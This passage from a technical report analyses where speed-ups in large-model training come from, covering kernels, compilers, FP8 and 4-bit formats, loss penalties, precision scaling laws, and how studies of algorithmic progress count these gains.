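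*TorchTitan* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the same compiler on a more relevant job, training Llama 3.1 8B on H100s. Compilation raised throughput by 6.6% on eight chips, from 6,258 to 6,674 tokens per second per chip, and by 14.8% on 128 chips. Adding FP8 raised the total gain to 50% on eight chips and 65% on 128.

The comparison adds FP8 only after the compiler, so it doesn't show what FP8 would have gained alone. FP8 needs extra small operations to calculate scale factors and convert numbers, and a compiler can merge these into neighbouring kernels. Some of the speedup measured with FP8 therefore probably depends on the compiler.

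### ByteDance's breakdown of a whole system

The MegaScale paper contains one of the clearest breakdowns of a full training system. ByteDance trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 256 A100-generation GPUs, starting from Megatron-LM and measuring MFU after adding each change. The last column is calculated from the MFU figures.

| Change added | MFU afterwards | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
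| Megatron-LM, unchanged | 47.7% | |
| Attention and feed-forward layers run side by side | 52.3% | 9.6% |
| Attention limited to a window of nearby tokens | 53.3% | 1.9% |
| Communication overlapped with computation (three changes) | 59.5% | 11.6% |
| Better kernels | 61.2% | 2.9% |
| Faster data loading and removal of slow code | 62.3% | 1.8% |
| Three times the batch, with a different optimizer | 65.3% | 4.8% |

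In total, MFU rose by a factor of 1.37. Better kernels raised it by 2.9%, even though this step included FlashAttention-2 and fused kernels for normalization and the activation function. Hiding communication contributed four times as much. The small kernel gain is in line with Dao's 4% to 8% for sequences of similar length.

About half of the total came from changes to the model or the training recipe. Running attention and feed-forward layers side by side changes what the network computes, because the feed-forward layer no longer receives the attention layer's output. Limiting attention to a window also changes the computation. ByteDance checked that a model with 13 billion parameters reached a comparable loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) with these changes after more than 100 billion tokens. They still count as algorithmic under Bartoldson and colleagues' definition.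 The changes that did not alter the computation raised MFU from 53.3% to 62.3%, an increase of 17%.

The proportions would probably differ on a larger cluster. With a fixed batch, MegaScale's advantage over Megatron-LM grew from 1.21× on 3,072 GPUs to 1.34× on 12,288. Communication takes up more of the step when more chips share the same batch, so hiding it helps more and faster kernels help less.

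ByteDance's later system for mixture-of-experts models, described in *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), trained a 352-billion-parameter model 1.74 to 1.79 times as fast as Megatron-LM. Like the 1.37×, that result can't be credited to kernels, because it compares two complete systems.

### Why credit depends on order

ByteDance added the larger batch last and gained 3.0 percentage points of MFU. In another experiment in the same paper, ByteDance ran the unchanged Megatron-LM with the larger batch on 256 GPUs, which shows the effect of adding the larger batch first.

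| | Unchanged Megatron-LM | With all of ByteDance's other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of 256 | 47.7% | 62.3% |
| Batch of 768 | 53.0% | 65.3% |

The larger batch adds 5.3 points to the original system but 3.0 to the improved one. The two sets of changes probably overlap because they reduce some of the same waiting. A larger batch spreads the communication at the end of each step over more computing, while ByteDance's scheduling hides part of that communication.

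These four numbers are enough to compare three ways of assigning credit. An engineer can add each change alone to the original system, remove each change alone from the finished system, or average each change's contribution over every possible order of adding the changes. The last method gives the Shapley value from game theory.

| Method | Larger batch | All other changes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
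| Add one change to the original | 5.3 points | 14.6 points | 19.9 points |
| Remove one change from the finished system | 3.0 points | 12.3 points | 15.3 points |
| Average over both orders | 4.15 points | 13.45 points | 17.6 points |

The true total is 17.6 points. The gains from adding each change on its own sum to more than that, and the losses from removing each one on its own sum to less. Only the average over different orders of adding them sums to the total. But somebody deciding whether to adopt a kernel needs to know how much it adds to the system they already have, which an average over orders nobody will follow doesn't measure.

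Averaging also takes a lot of compute. ByteDance's table has eight steps after the baseline, which can be combined in 256 ways and put in 40,320 orders. Each combination needs its own run on hundreds of chips. The measurements are also noisy. Tao and colleagues saw a 16% spread between identical launches on another system, and several of ByteDance's steps add less than 3%. This is presumably why most teams publish a single sequence, in whatever order they chose.

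Removing changes one at a time can hide the most important part of a system. Ansel and colleagues removed parts of PyTorch's compiler, which merges operations in two separate stages. With everything switched on, a group of language models trained about 1.45 times as fast as without the compiler. Removing either merging stage reduced the speedup to roughly 1.3 times, because the other stage did much of the same work. Removing both made training slower than it was without the compiler.

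The percentage gain from a change can depend on the order in which changes are applied, even when they don't affect each other. If a training step takes 100 seconds and two changes each save 20 seconds, whichever is applied first cuts the step to 80 seconds, a 25% rise in throughput. The other then cuts it to 60 seconds, a 33% rise.

### NVIDIA's itemized gains on DeepSeek-V3

NVIDIA published a partial breakdown of its 2026 work on DeepSeek-V3, the work behind the 1.27-fold gain on the GB300.

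| Change | Gain in training speed |
|---|---|
| Merged kernels, and launching the whole training step as one unit | over 8% |
| Faster expert routing and exchange of tokens between chips | 5% |
| Better overlap of communication with computation | 8% |
| More even division of layers between chips | 4% |
| 8-bit arithmetic in attention | not given |

The four figures multiply to 1.08 × 1.05 × 1.08 × 1.04 = 1.27, the same as the reported total. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the product omits 8-bit attention, which NVIDIA credits with its own speed-up. If that change gained 3%, the product would be 1.31. NVIDIA also listed the individual gains as part of its MLPerf entry but measured the total between two public software releases, so the starting points may differ and some of the gains may overlap.

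At least two of the changes depend on each other. NVIDIA's method of overlapping communication originally gave the CPU so much extra work that it became a bottleneck, and CUDA Graphs removed that bottleneck. The 8% for overlap therefore belongs partly to CUDA Graphs, which NVIDIA lists under a different item. The breakdown doesn't fully separate kernels from precision either. NVIDIA made the routing kernels faster partly by switching them from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers, and balanced the chips' work partly by using 8-bit arithmetic in the final layer.

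In the routing work, too, a large kernel speed-up made the whole step only slightly faster. The router's kernels became five times as fast, but all the work on routing and token exchange together made the step only 5% faster. The router therefore took at most about 6% of the step's time beforehand, even if it accounted for the entire gain.

The gain a compiler or a set of kernels gives one model is a poor guide to what it will give another. Merged kernels and CUDA Graphs, the first item in the list, made DeepSeek-V3 a little over 8% faster, but they made GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller mixture of experts, 93% faster. They cut the time per step by about 7% for DeepSeek-V3 and 48% for GPT-OSS 20B. Smaller models have smaller kernels, so launching them and moving their data probably took up much more of GPT-OSS 20B's step.

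### Kernels written by AI

Language models can now write and tune kernels, and companies often announce the results as speed-ups of individual kernels. The most useful case is AlphaEvolve, because Google DeepMind also published the effect on training. In this system, Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the basis for further changes. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

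These two figures imply how much of the training time the kernel took. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel's running time fell by 18.7%, so saving 1% of the total requires a share of 1 ÷ 18.7, or 5.3%. If the running time itself fell by 23%, the share is 4.3%. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the DeepMind researcher Alexander Novikov describes the 23% as an improvement in running time, which supports the second reading.

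The two reported figures are consistent with each other on either reading. The implied share is imprecise, though, because Google DeepMind rounded the 1%. The unrounded figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, which puts the share between about 2% and 8%. If the share was about 5%, a kernel that took no time would have cut training time by about 5%.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%, but Google DeepMind did not report the effect on training. If attention took 20% of the time in a training step, this speedup would raise throughput by at most 5%.

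Savings of 1% matter on a training run that costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and many such savings could add up if tuning each kernel took little work. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. If AI tuned ten kernels that each took 5% of the training step and made each 1.23 times as fast, throughput would rise by about 10%. Engineers don't usually have time to tune every minor kernel for every new chip, so AI may help most with kernels they would otherwise leave untuned.

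Production results published since then are hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update one year later, gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. It reports that Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models and improved the model's quality. A faster kernel that does the same calculation wouldn't improve quality, so AlphaEvolve probably changed the model or the training recipe too. The update doesn't describe the original code or the chips. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up the training and running of models of the forces between atoms roughly 4×, but that result has no published baseline either.

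Other companies have reported larger gains on individual kernels:

- Gimlet Labs' *Benchmarking AI-generated CUDA kernels on an H100* gives an average speed-up of about 1.8× over PyTorch, including its compiler, on a set of test problems called KernelBench.
- Databricks' *Achieving extreme efficiency through specialized GPU kernel generation* reports kernels for running a Qwen model that were 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best in vLLM, a popular program for serving models.

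Neither is a training result, and both companies measured their own systems. Databricks also describes how a test can make AI-written kernels look better than they are. For example, a kernel could reuse code compiled during an earlier attempt and appear to take less time than one built from scratch.

More realistic test problems only partly help. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, tested its agents on 235 problems that NVIDIA drew from more than 124 production models. A simple average of the speed-ups on such problems still gives a kernel that takes 0.1% of step time as much weight as one that takes 20%. Estimating the effect on training requires each kernel's share of step time as well as its speed-up.

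It is also getting harder to tell which kernels AI wrote. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) discloses that AI tools helped with the code, experiments and analysis, and that the author checked the results and took responsibility for them. Gains that companies credit to their engineers may increasingly come from AI-assisted work of this kind.

The largest published speed-up of training code by AI is about 52×, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. The average speed-up rose from about 3× with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52× with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours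 to reach 4×.

The starting code evidently had a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the result depends heavily on how much room there was and shouldn't be read as a speed-up of real-world training. In its system cards for earlier Claude models, Anthropic describes what appears to be the same test as training a small language model on CPUs only, without the accelerator chips, the networks between them or the hand-tuned kernels of a frontier run. Comparing models on the same task is more informative, and that comparison shows a very large improvement in a year.

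A 52-fold gain is impossible for a frontier run that is already reasonably efficient, if the arithmetic and number format stay the same. MFU can't exceed 100%, so the original run would have to use less than 2% of its chips' peak. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B ran at 41%, so reaching 100% would make it only 2.4 times faster. Pedersen and colleagues measured a ceiling of 74% for a power-limited H100, which would reduce the possible gain to 1.8 times.

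## How much does lower numerical precision add?

Lower precision raises a chip's peak throughput, while better kernels and compilers bring the chip closer to that peak. On the H100, peak throughput is twice as high in FP8 as in BF16. Blackwell chips can multiply 4-bit numbers at four times the BF16 rate on the GB200 and six times on the GB300, according to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Training speeds up by much less, usually by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. Part of that gain can be lost because a model trained at lower precision tends to learn slightly less from each token.

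### How a model trains on 4-bit numbers

The 4-bit numbers that Blackwell multiplies can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negatives of these. To fit real weights into that range, the software divides each small block of numbers by a shared scale factor and rounds the results. The chip multiplies by the scale factor afterwards. If the largest number in a block is 12, a scale factor of 2 turns it into 6, which can be stored exactly. A 5 becomes 2.5, which is rounded to 2 or 3 and comes back as 4 or 6. A 0.4 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. One unusually large number, an outlier, can therefore make the other numbers in its block lose precision or round to zero.

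Smaller blocks limit the damage. MXFP4, an open standard, has one scale factor for every 32 numbers, and that factor must be a power of two. NVFP4 has one for every 16, stored in FP8 so that it can take values between powers of two, plus another for the whole matrix. Including the block scales, MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 uses 4.5, a little over a quarter of what BF16 needs. For its FP8 weights, DeepSeek-V3 has one scale factor per 128-by-128 block, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

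Scaling alone isn't enough to make 4-bit training work well. NVIDIA's recipe also uses a random Hadamard transform to mix values in groups of 16 before some multiplications, which spreads an outlier over its neighbours. The transform cancels out in the multiplication. For gradients (the values the optimizer uses to change each weight), the recipe uses stochastic rounding, which rounds 2.5 up to 3 half the time and down to 2 half the time. Ordinary rounding could push many small errors in the same direction over a long run.

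Some parts of the model stay in higher precision. DeepSeek kept the original precision for attention, normalization, the router, and the layers that read in tokens and produce predictions. NVIDIA's recipe does much the same and also leaves about 15% of the large matrix multiplications in BF16, mostly near the end of the network. Leaving some of them in BF16 seems to be necessary. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with all of these multiplications in NVFP4, and training broke down after about 300 billion tokens.

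### How much of the higher peak reaches training

The parts left in BF16 limit the gain, as Amdahl's law predicts. If 15% of the multiplication stays in BF16 and the rest runs four times as fast, multiplication as a whole becomes 1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4) = 2.8 times as fast. If multiplication originally took 70% of the step time, the whole step becomes 1.8 times as fast.

Converting numbers takes time too. To set NVFP4's scale for a whole matrix, the software has to make an extra pass through memory to find the largest value. The Hadamard transforms add more work. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that removing the transforms and moving the last 16 BF16 layers to NVFP4 made the forward and backward passes of an 8-billion-parameter model 21% faster on a GB200.

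In Patel and Nishball's series on 128 H100s, FP8 training was 1.46 times as fast as BF16 training in December 2024, although FP8 doubles the chip's peak throughput. FP8 reached 782 TFLOP/s per chip, or 39.5% of its peak of 1,979, while BF16 reached 534, or 54% of its peak of 989. FP8 also used 32% less energy per token, 2.46 joules instead of 3.63, so at its higher speed the chips drew about the same power as in BF16.

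The same calculation gives 1.74× for January 2024, when the BF16 code was probably less well tuned. Comparing December's FP8 with January's BF16 would give 2.3×, but that ratio would include a year of kernel work as well as the change of format. A ratio between formats is only meaningful if engineers have tuned both about equally well.

For 4-bit formats, the best comparisons come from small models. *Quartet II* (2026) trained five models in NVFP4 on B200s, and training ran from 1.48 times as fast as in BF16 with 3.3 billion parameters to 1.68 times as fast with 11 billion. Larger models gain more because they spend a larger share of their time on large multiplications. On an RTX 5090, a consumer card, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained 1.85 times as fast as in BF16. Operations that the 4-bit recipe doesn't speed up took about 60% of the time in that 4-bit run, so training would have been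 only another 1.7 times as fast even if the 4-bit multiplications took no time.

NVIDIA's own comparison gives a similar result. *NVIDIA NVFP4 Training Delivers 1.59x Speed Boost Without Accuracy Loss* (Wang, 2026) reports that NVIDIA trained Llama 3 8B at 1,850 TFLOP/s per chip in NVFP4 and 1,165 in BF16.

The table compares the rise in peak with the rise in throughput, with BF16 as the baseline throughout.

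| Chip and model | Format | Rise in peak | Rise in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 H100s, GPT-3 175B, January 2024 | FP8 | 2× | 1.74× |
| 128 H100s, GPT-3 175B, December 2024 | FP8 | 2× | 1.46× |
| 2,304 H100s, Llama 3 405B | FP8 | 2× | about 1.6× |
| 2,048 H100s, Llama 3 70B | FP8 | 2× | 1.32× |
| B200, models of 3.3 to 11 billion parameters | NVFP4 | 4× | 1.48× to 1.68× |
| GB200, Llama 8B, NVIDIA's library | NVFP4 | 4× | 1.47× |
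| GB200, Llama 8B, custom kernels | MXFP4 | 4× | 2.0× |

The last two rows come from *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, by Robert Hu. His kernels merge the conversion to 4 bits with neighbouring operations, which removes much of the overhead. The comparison isn't quite even, because his custom runs processed twice as many texts at a time on each chip and the BF16 run discarded and recomputed more of its activations.

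Other 4-bit results are much weaker. In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, a distributed run that used NVFP4 for the model's large multiplications and FP8 for part of attention was only 1.11 times as fast as BF16, and its final loss was about 2% higher. A version that used MXFP4 for part of attention became unstable.

The gain may be harder to achieve on NVIDIA's next-generation chips, because arithmetic speed is again growing faster than bandwidth. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) notes that Vera Rubin has 3.5 times the FP8 speed of the GB300 but only 1.67 times the bandwidth between chips in the same system.

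### The MLPerf result for NVFP4

The best-known result for a large model comes from two MLPerf rounds in 2025. In v5.0, NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 405B on GB200s in FP8. In v5.1, it switched to NVFP4 and reported up to 1.4 times the v5.0 performance at a similar scale.

NVIDIA's software also changed between the rounds, so the format can't account for the whole gain, but it probably accounts for most of it. Without a change of format, NVIDIA's own figures for dense Llama models of 70 and 405 billion parameters on Blackwell rose only 5% to 8% over slightly longer periods. Dividing 1.4 by 1.05 to 1.08 leaves a gain of about 1.3× for NVFP4 over FP8, compared with a 2× increase in peak throughput.

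MLPerf measures the time to reach a target quality, so the 1.4× already includes any extra tokens that NVFP4 needed. This makes it more informative than a throughput figure. But MLPerf runs finish in minutes, so they could miss a loss of quality that only appears weeks into a real run. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of NVFP4 recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first.

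### Loss gaps in large training runs

DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, is the best-documented large FP8 run. Before that run, DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 on two smaller mixture-of-experts models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the loss differed by less than 0.25%. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives the sizes of the test models as 16 and 230 billion parameters.

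To test NVFP4, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an FP8 version. The NVFP4 model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run, then ended slightly more than 1.5% higher as the learning rate fell. Scores on most tests hardly differed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model's average coding score was lower, at 56.7% against 59.5%, but NVIDIA suspects the gap is noise.

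The largest published NVFP4 training run produced Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports an average loss gap to BF16 of less than 0.4%.

That figure is uncertain because NVIDIA compared the model only with copies that it switched to BF16 partway through training. It made the copies after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens. In the first two copies, the gap grew from about 0.27% to about 0.33%. A model trained in BF16 from the start might have been further ahead. The third gap shrank to 0.03%, but training became unstable in both formats around then, so this isn't good evidence that NVFP4's disadvantage had disappeared.

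| Model | Format and reference | Tokens | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek test models, 16B and 230B | FP8 against BF16 | about 1 trillion each | below 0.25% |
| NVIDIA 12B | NVFP4 against FP8 | 10 trillion | slightly above 1.5% at the end |
| Nemotron-H 8B | NVFP4 against BF16 | 1 trillion | below 1.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | NVFP4 against BF16 | 1 trillion | below 0.81% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B | NVFP4 against short BF16 continuations | 20 trillion | below 0.4% |

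The Nemotron-H and Nano results are from Agrusa and colleagues, who combined several published techniques into a new recipe. The recipe reduced the gap by 0.24 percentage points on the 8B model and 0.36 on the 30B model. Both improvements are several times larger than the difference between repeated runs, which was at most 0.06%. The gap appears to shrink as models get larger, but the models also differ in architecture, and NVIDIA measured Ultra's gap more favourably. NVIDIA produced or co-wrote every NVFP4 result in the table, and it sells the chips that make the format worthwhile.

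### Subtracting the lost quality

A faster run that ends with a worse model isn't a pure gain. To put both effects into one number, divide the speed-up by the extra training needed to recover the loss:

**net gain = speed-up ÷ (tokens needed in the smaller format ÷ tokens needed in the reference format)**

If a format makes training 1.4 times as fast but needs 5% more tokens to reach the same loss, the net gain is 1.4 ÷ 1.05 = 1.33×. If it needs 20% more, the gain falls to 1.17×, and at 40% more there is no gain.

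In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS 20B at AMD to the MLPerf target loss. Training took 15,360 steps in BF16 and 18,432 steps, or 20% more, with a standard MXFP4 recipe. The extra steps came partly from weights that kept flipping between two neighbouring 4-bit values. Detecting these weights and resetting each to its current 4-bit value cut the total to 16,128 steps, 5% more than BF16.

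The 5% is a rough figure. AMD checked the loss only every 768 steps, which is 5% of the BF16 run, so the true overhead could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10%. The run also used only around 2 billion tokens. AMD's chips had no 4-bit circuits, so the software simulated MXFP4's rounding and then multiplied in higher precision. The experiment therefore measures the denominator of the formula but not the speed-up.

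Most reports on large runs give a loss gap instead of the extra tokens needed to close it, and closing even a small gap can take many more tokens. When NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, MXFP4 ended with about 2.5% higher loss than BF16, and NVFP4 with about 1.5% higher. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to close that gap of about one percentage point and match NVFP4.

Wang and colleagues' results imply a similar rate. Gaps of 0.2% and 0.4% at the end of their run correspond to 5% and 20% more steps, or about 27% and 57% more steps per percentage point. The table uses NVIDIA's rate of 36% per point, compounded, for a format that makes training 1.5 times as fast.

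| Loss gap | Extra training needed | Net gain from a 1.5× speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 8% | 1.39× |
| 0.4% | 13% | 1.33× |
| 0.8% | 28% | 1.17× |
| 1.2% | 45% | 1.04× |
| 1.5% | 59% | 0.95× |

This is a rough conversion from a single experiment. The rate is probably higher on longer runs, because each additional token reduces the loss by less. Under this conversion, FP8 and Nemotron 3 Ultra would keep most of their published speed-up, while the 8-billion-parameter NVFP4 model would lose nearly all of it.

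NVIDIA responds that users don't care about loss. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that NVIDIA tested switching a model from NVFP4 to MXFP8 late in training. The loss improved, but scores on downstream tasks showed no sustained gain, so NVIDIA kept NVFP4 for the whole run. Judged by downstream scores, the extra training needed to offset the lower precision may be close to zero.

These tests are too noisy to show a difference of this size. Agrusa and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter recipe three times, and the MMLU-Pro scores varied by almost 10% in relative terms. A model could easily be missing the equivalent of 20% of its training without such a test showing it. Equal scores are evidence against large failures, but they don't establish that lower precision does no harm.

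Developers can also trade some speed for quality. NVIDIA found that switching its NVFP4 model to BF16 while the learning rate falls closes much of the quality gap. If NVFP4 is 1.5 times as fast as BF16 and the last 20% of tokens run in BF16, the run takes 0.8 ÷ 1.5 + 0.2 = 73% as long as one entirely in BF16, a speed-up of 1.36×.

Hu's runs on Llama 8B show that the choice of recipe matters. His fastest version was twice as fast as BF16, but its loss after 160 billion tokens was 6.5% higher. Adding Hadamard transforms to some multiplications reduced the speed by less than 2% and narrowed the gap to 2.1%. By the conversion above, the version with transforms has almost no net gain, while NVIDIA's slower recipe with four BF16 blocks (1.44×, with a 0.87% gap) has a net gain of about 1.1×. On a separate validation set, however, Hu's version with transforms had a slightly lower loss than BF16.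 He trained each model only once, so it isn't clear which result to believe.

### Precision scaling laws

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits. They proposed that training in lower precision makes a model behave as if it had fewer parameters. When everything runs at the same precision P, the effective number is

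**effective parameters = parameters × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³**

where γ is a constant fitted to experiments. With an illustrative γ of 2, an 8-bit model behaves as if it had 95% of its parameters, and a 4-bit model as if it had 65%. Making up for this takes 1.06 times as many parameters at 8 bits and 1.55 times as many at 4 bits. Since the arithmetic per token grows with the number of parameters, 4-bit training would have to be more than 1.55 times as fast as 16-bit training to pay off. Kumar and colleagues concluded that training a larger model in lower precision may be the best use of a compute budget.

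*QuEST* (2025) kept the idea but fitted a separate multiplier for each precision. With a better rounding method, it found that about 4 bits gave the best trade-off on small models. The penalty therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the number of bits, and a law fitted to one recipe can overstate it for a later one.

*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) tested the 2024 law and found large errors in its predictions at low precision. Its revised law accounts for how a format divides its bits between range and detail, and how many numbers share a scale factor (the block size). The revised law also predicts that, at low precision, more training data makes the model worse beyond a certain amount. That amount is greater for larger models and smaller blocks.

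NVIDIA's large runs haven't clearly reached such a limit. Nemotron 3 Ultra's initial gap to BF16 was 0.27% after 5 trillion tokens and 0.25% after 16 trillion, but Ultra kept its most sensitive layers in higher precision. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 30-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, the gap grew throughout training with every recipe they tried.

The newest law, in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026), predicts that the best precision rises with the compute budget, from NVFP4 for smaller budgets to MXFP8 for larger ones. The switch happens first in the forward pass and later in the backward pass. The budgets at which it happens depend on how fast each format runs in practice. The main analysis assumes that MXFP8 is 1.8 times as fast as BF16. If it is only 1.6 or 1.4 times as fast, which is closer to most of the whole-step gains on the H100,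 NVFP4 remains best up to larger budgets.

If the law is right, 4-bit training could be more worthwhile for mid-sized models than for the largest ones. The smaller gap on Nemotron 3 Ultra seems to suggest the opposite, but NVIDIA compared 4-bit training only with BF16 on that model, so the run doesn't show whether MXFP8 would have been better.

### Is the gain hardware or software?

The argument for crediting hardware with the speedup is that a chip multiplies 4-bit numbers faster only if it has circuits for them. AMD's experiment reproduced the rounding of MXFP4 on a chip without those circuits, and the extra conversions could only slow it down. The H100 also lacks them, so no training recipe would have made NVFP4 training fast on it.

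But FP8 circuits weren't enough on their own. NVIDIA's library had supported FP8 training for some time before DeepSeek-V3, yet *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* notes that no open-source large model had been trained that way. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that earlier FP8 recipes weren't stable enough to save money, and takes DeepSeek's need for custom kernels as confirmation. The H100 added up FP8 products with limited precision, so DeepSeek's kernels regularly moved the partial sums to other circuits that add in 32 bits. Closed laboratories may have solved the problem earlier without publishing their solutions.

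Software also causes large differences in efficiency between recipes on the same chip. NVFP4 and MXFP4 have the same peak speed on Blackwell, but in NVIDIA's test MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. Hu's custom kernels ran NVFP4 18% faster than NVIDIA's library did, though with a larger batch on each chip.

Neither half produces a gain without the other, so any split of the credit is a convention. The Shapley value, which averages over both orders of adding them, would give each half of the credit. It's usually more useful to specify the comparison first. Someone tracking what the same H100s can do over time should count the move from BF16 to FP8 as a software gain, because the chips are the same. Someone comparing an H100 in BF16 with a GB200 in NVFP4 is measuring the combined effect of a new chip, a new format and newer software.

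NVIDIA's MLPerf results for training Llama 3.1 405B on 512 chips partly separate the effect of lower precision from that of newer hardware. Going from H100s to GB200s, with both in FP8, made training 2.2 times as fast. Switching the GB200s to NVFP4, along with other software changes, raised the speedup over the H100s to 3.2×, a further factor of about 1.45. Moving to GB300s raised it to 4.2×, a further factor of 1.3.

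The main risk is counting the format twice. The GB200's 4-bit peak is about five times the H100's FP8 peak, so a hardware trend based on each chip's highest listed speed already includes the gain from NVFP4. Adding the 1.45× as a software improvement would count that gain again. Measuring every chip by its BF16 peak avoids this, because the gain from smaller formats then counts only once, as higher throughput.

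## Do measures of algorithmic progress count these gains?

Most published rates of algorithmic progress leave out faster kernels, better compilers and lower-precision number formats. Researchers usually define algorithmic progress as the fall over time in the FLOP needed to reach a given capability, and a faster kernel doesn't change that number. Studies that measure the money, energy or time needed do include these gains, but they rarely separate them from the gains due to better algorithms.

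The difference matters when somebody combines a rate of progress with a figure for compute. Forecasters often multiply training FLOP by the efficiency of the algorithms to get "effective compute", according to an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. If a lab uses three times as many FLOP and its algorithms need half as many for the same result, it has six times the effective compute. Epoch AI calls the efficiency part "software progress", which is easy to misread because it covers better algorithms and data but excludes the software that makes chips run faster.

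### Studies that count FLOP

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated how much training compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. They multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images in the dataset and the number of passes through it. By 2019 the total had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months, or falling about 1.7× a year. The calculation doesn't include training time, so running the same operations with faster code doesn't change the result.

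*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fits a statistical model to the prediction errors of 231 language models. In this statistical model, better algorithms have the same effect as giving a network more parameters and more training data. Training FLOP is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the growth rates of these two effects add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The median estimate is a doubling every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or about 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×).

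According to Epoch AI's summary, the same project also attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in models to more compute and data, and 5% to 40% to better algorithms. If a lab gets more FLOP out of the chips it already has, the extra FLOP count toward the compute and data share, as if the lab had bought more hardware.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular innovations. They measured compute-equivalent gain, which is 10× if a new method matches the old one with a tenth of the FLOP. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they account for a total gain of 3,360× since 2012, or about 2.1× a year. Most of this gain comes from replacing LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, with transformers. They note that FlashAttention reduces time and energy without changing FLOP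 counts, so their measure excludes it.

Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× they take from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Better data, better tokenizers or errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap. Faster kernels can't explain it directly, because both totals are measured in FLOP. They could matter only indirectly, if somebody had assumed the wrong utilization when estimating an older model's FLOP.

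Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead of prediction error. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, then related the score to training FLOP:

**capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b**

Here k is how much capability increases with additional compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimates of k come from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within each generation shared a training recipe, and they average 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the FLOP needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6×. The range across the three generations was 1× to 50×.

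In the formula, a throughput gain raises the compute term and leaves b unchanged. If software lets a lab perform 59% more FLOP in the same run, capability rises by 0.168 × ln(1.59), or 0.08 points.

### Studies that count money, energy or time

Hernandez and Brown also looked at the dollar cost of training. The FLOP needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a later image network, fell about tenfold between 2015 and 2019. In DAWNBench, a public contest in fast and cheap training, the cost of reaching the same accuracy fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. Hernandez and Brown list hardware utilization among the causes, along with better algorithms, better chips and cheaper cloud services. OpenAI, where both worked, cites this mixture as a reason dollar cost is a less specific measure of algorithmic progress.

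Dividing 184 by 10 doesn't give the contribution of everything except algorithms. The two figures cover different periods, and the contest started from its own baseline, which may have been easy to beat.

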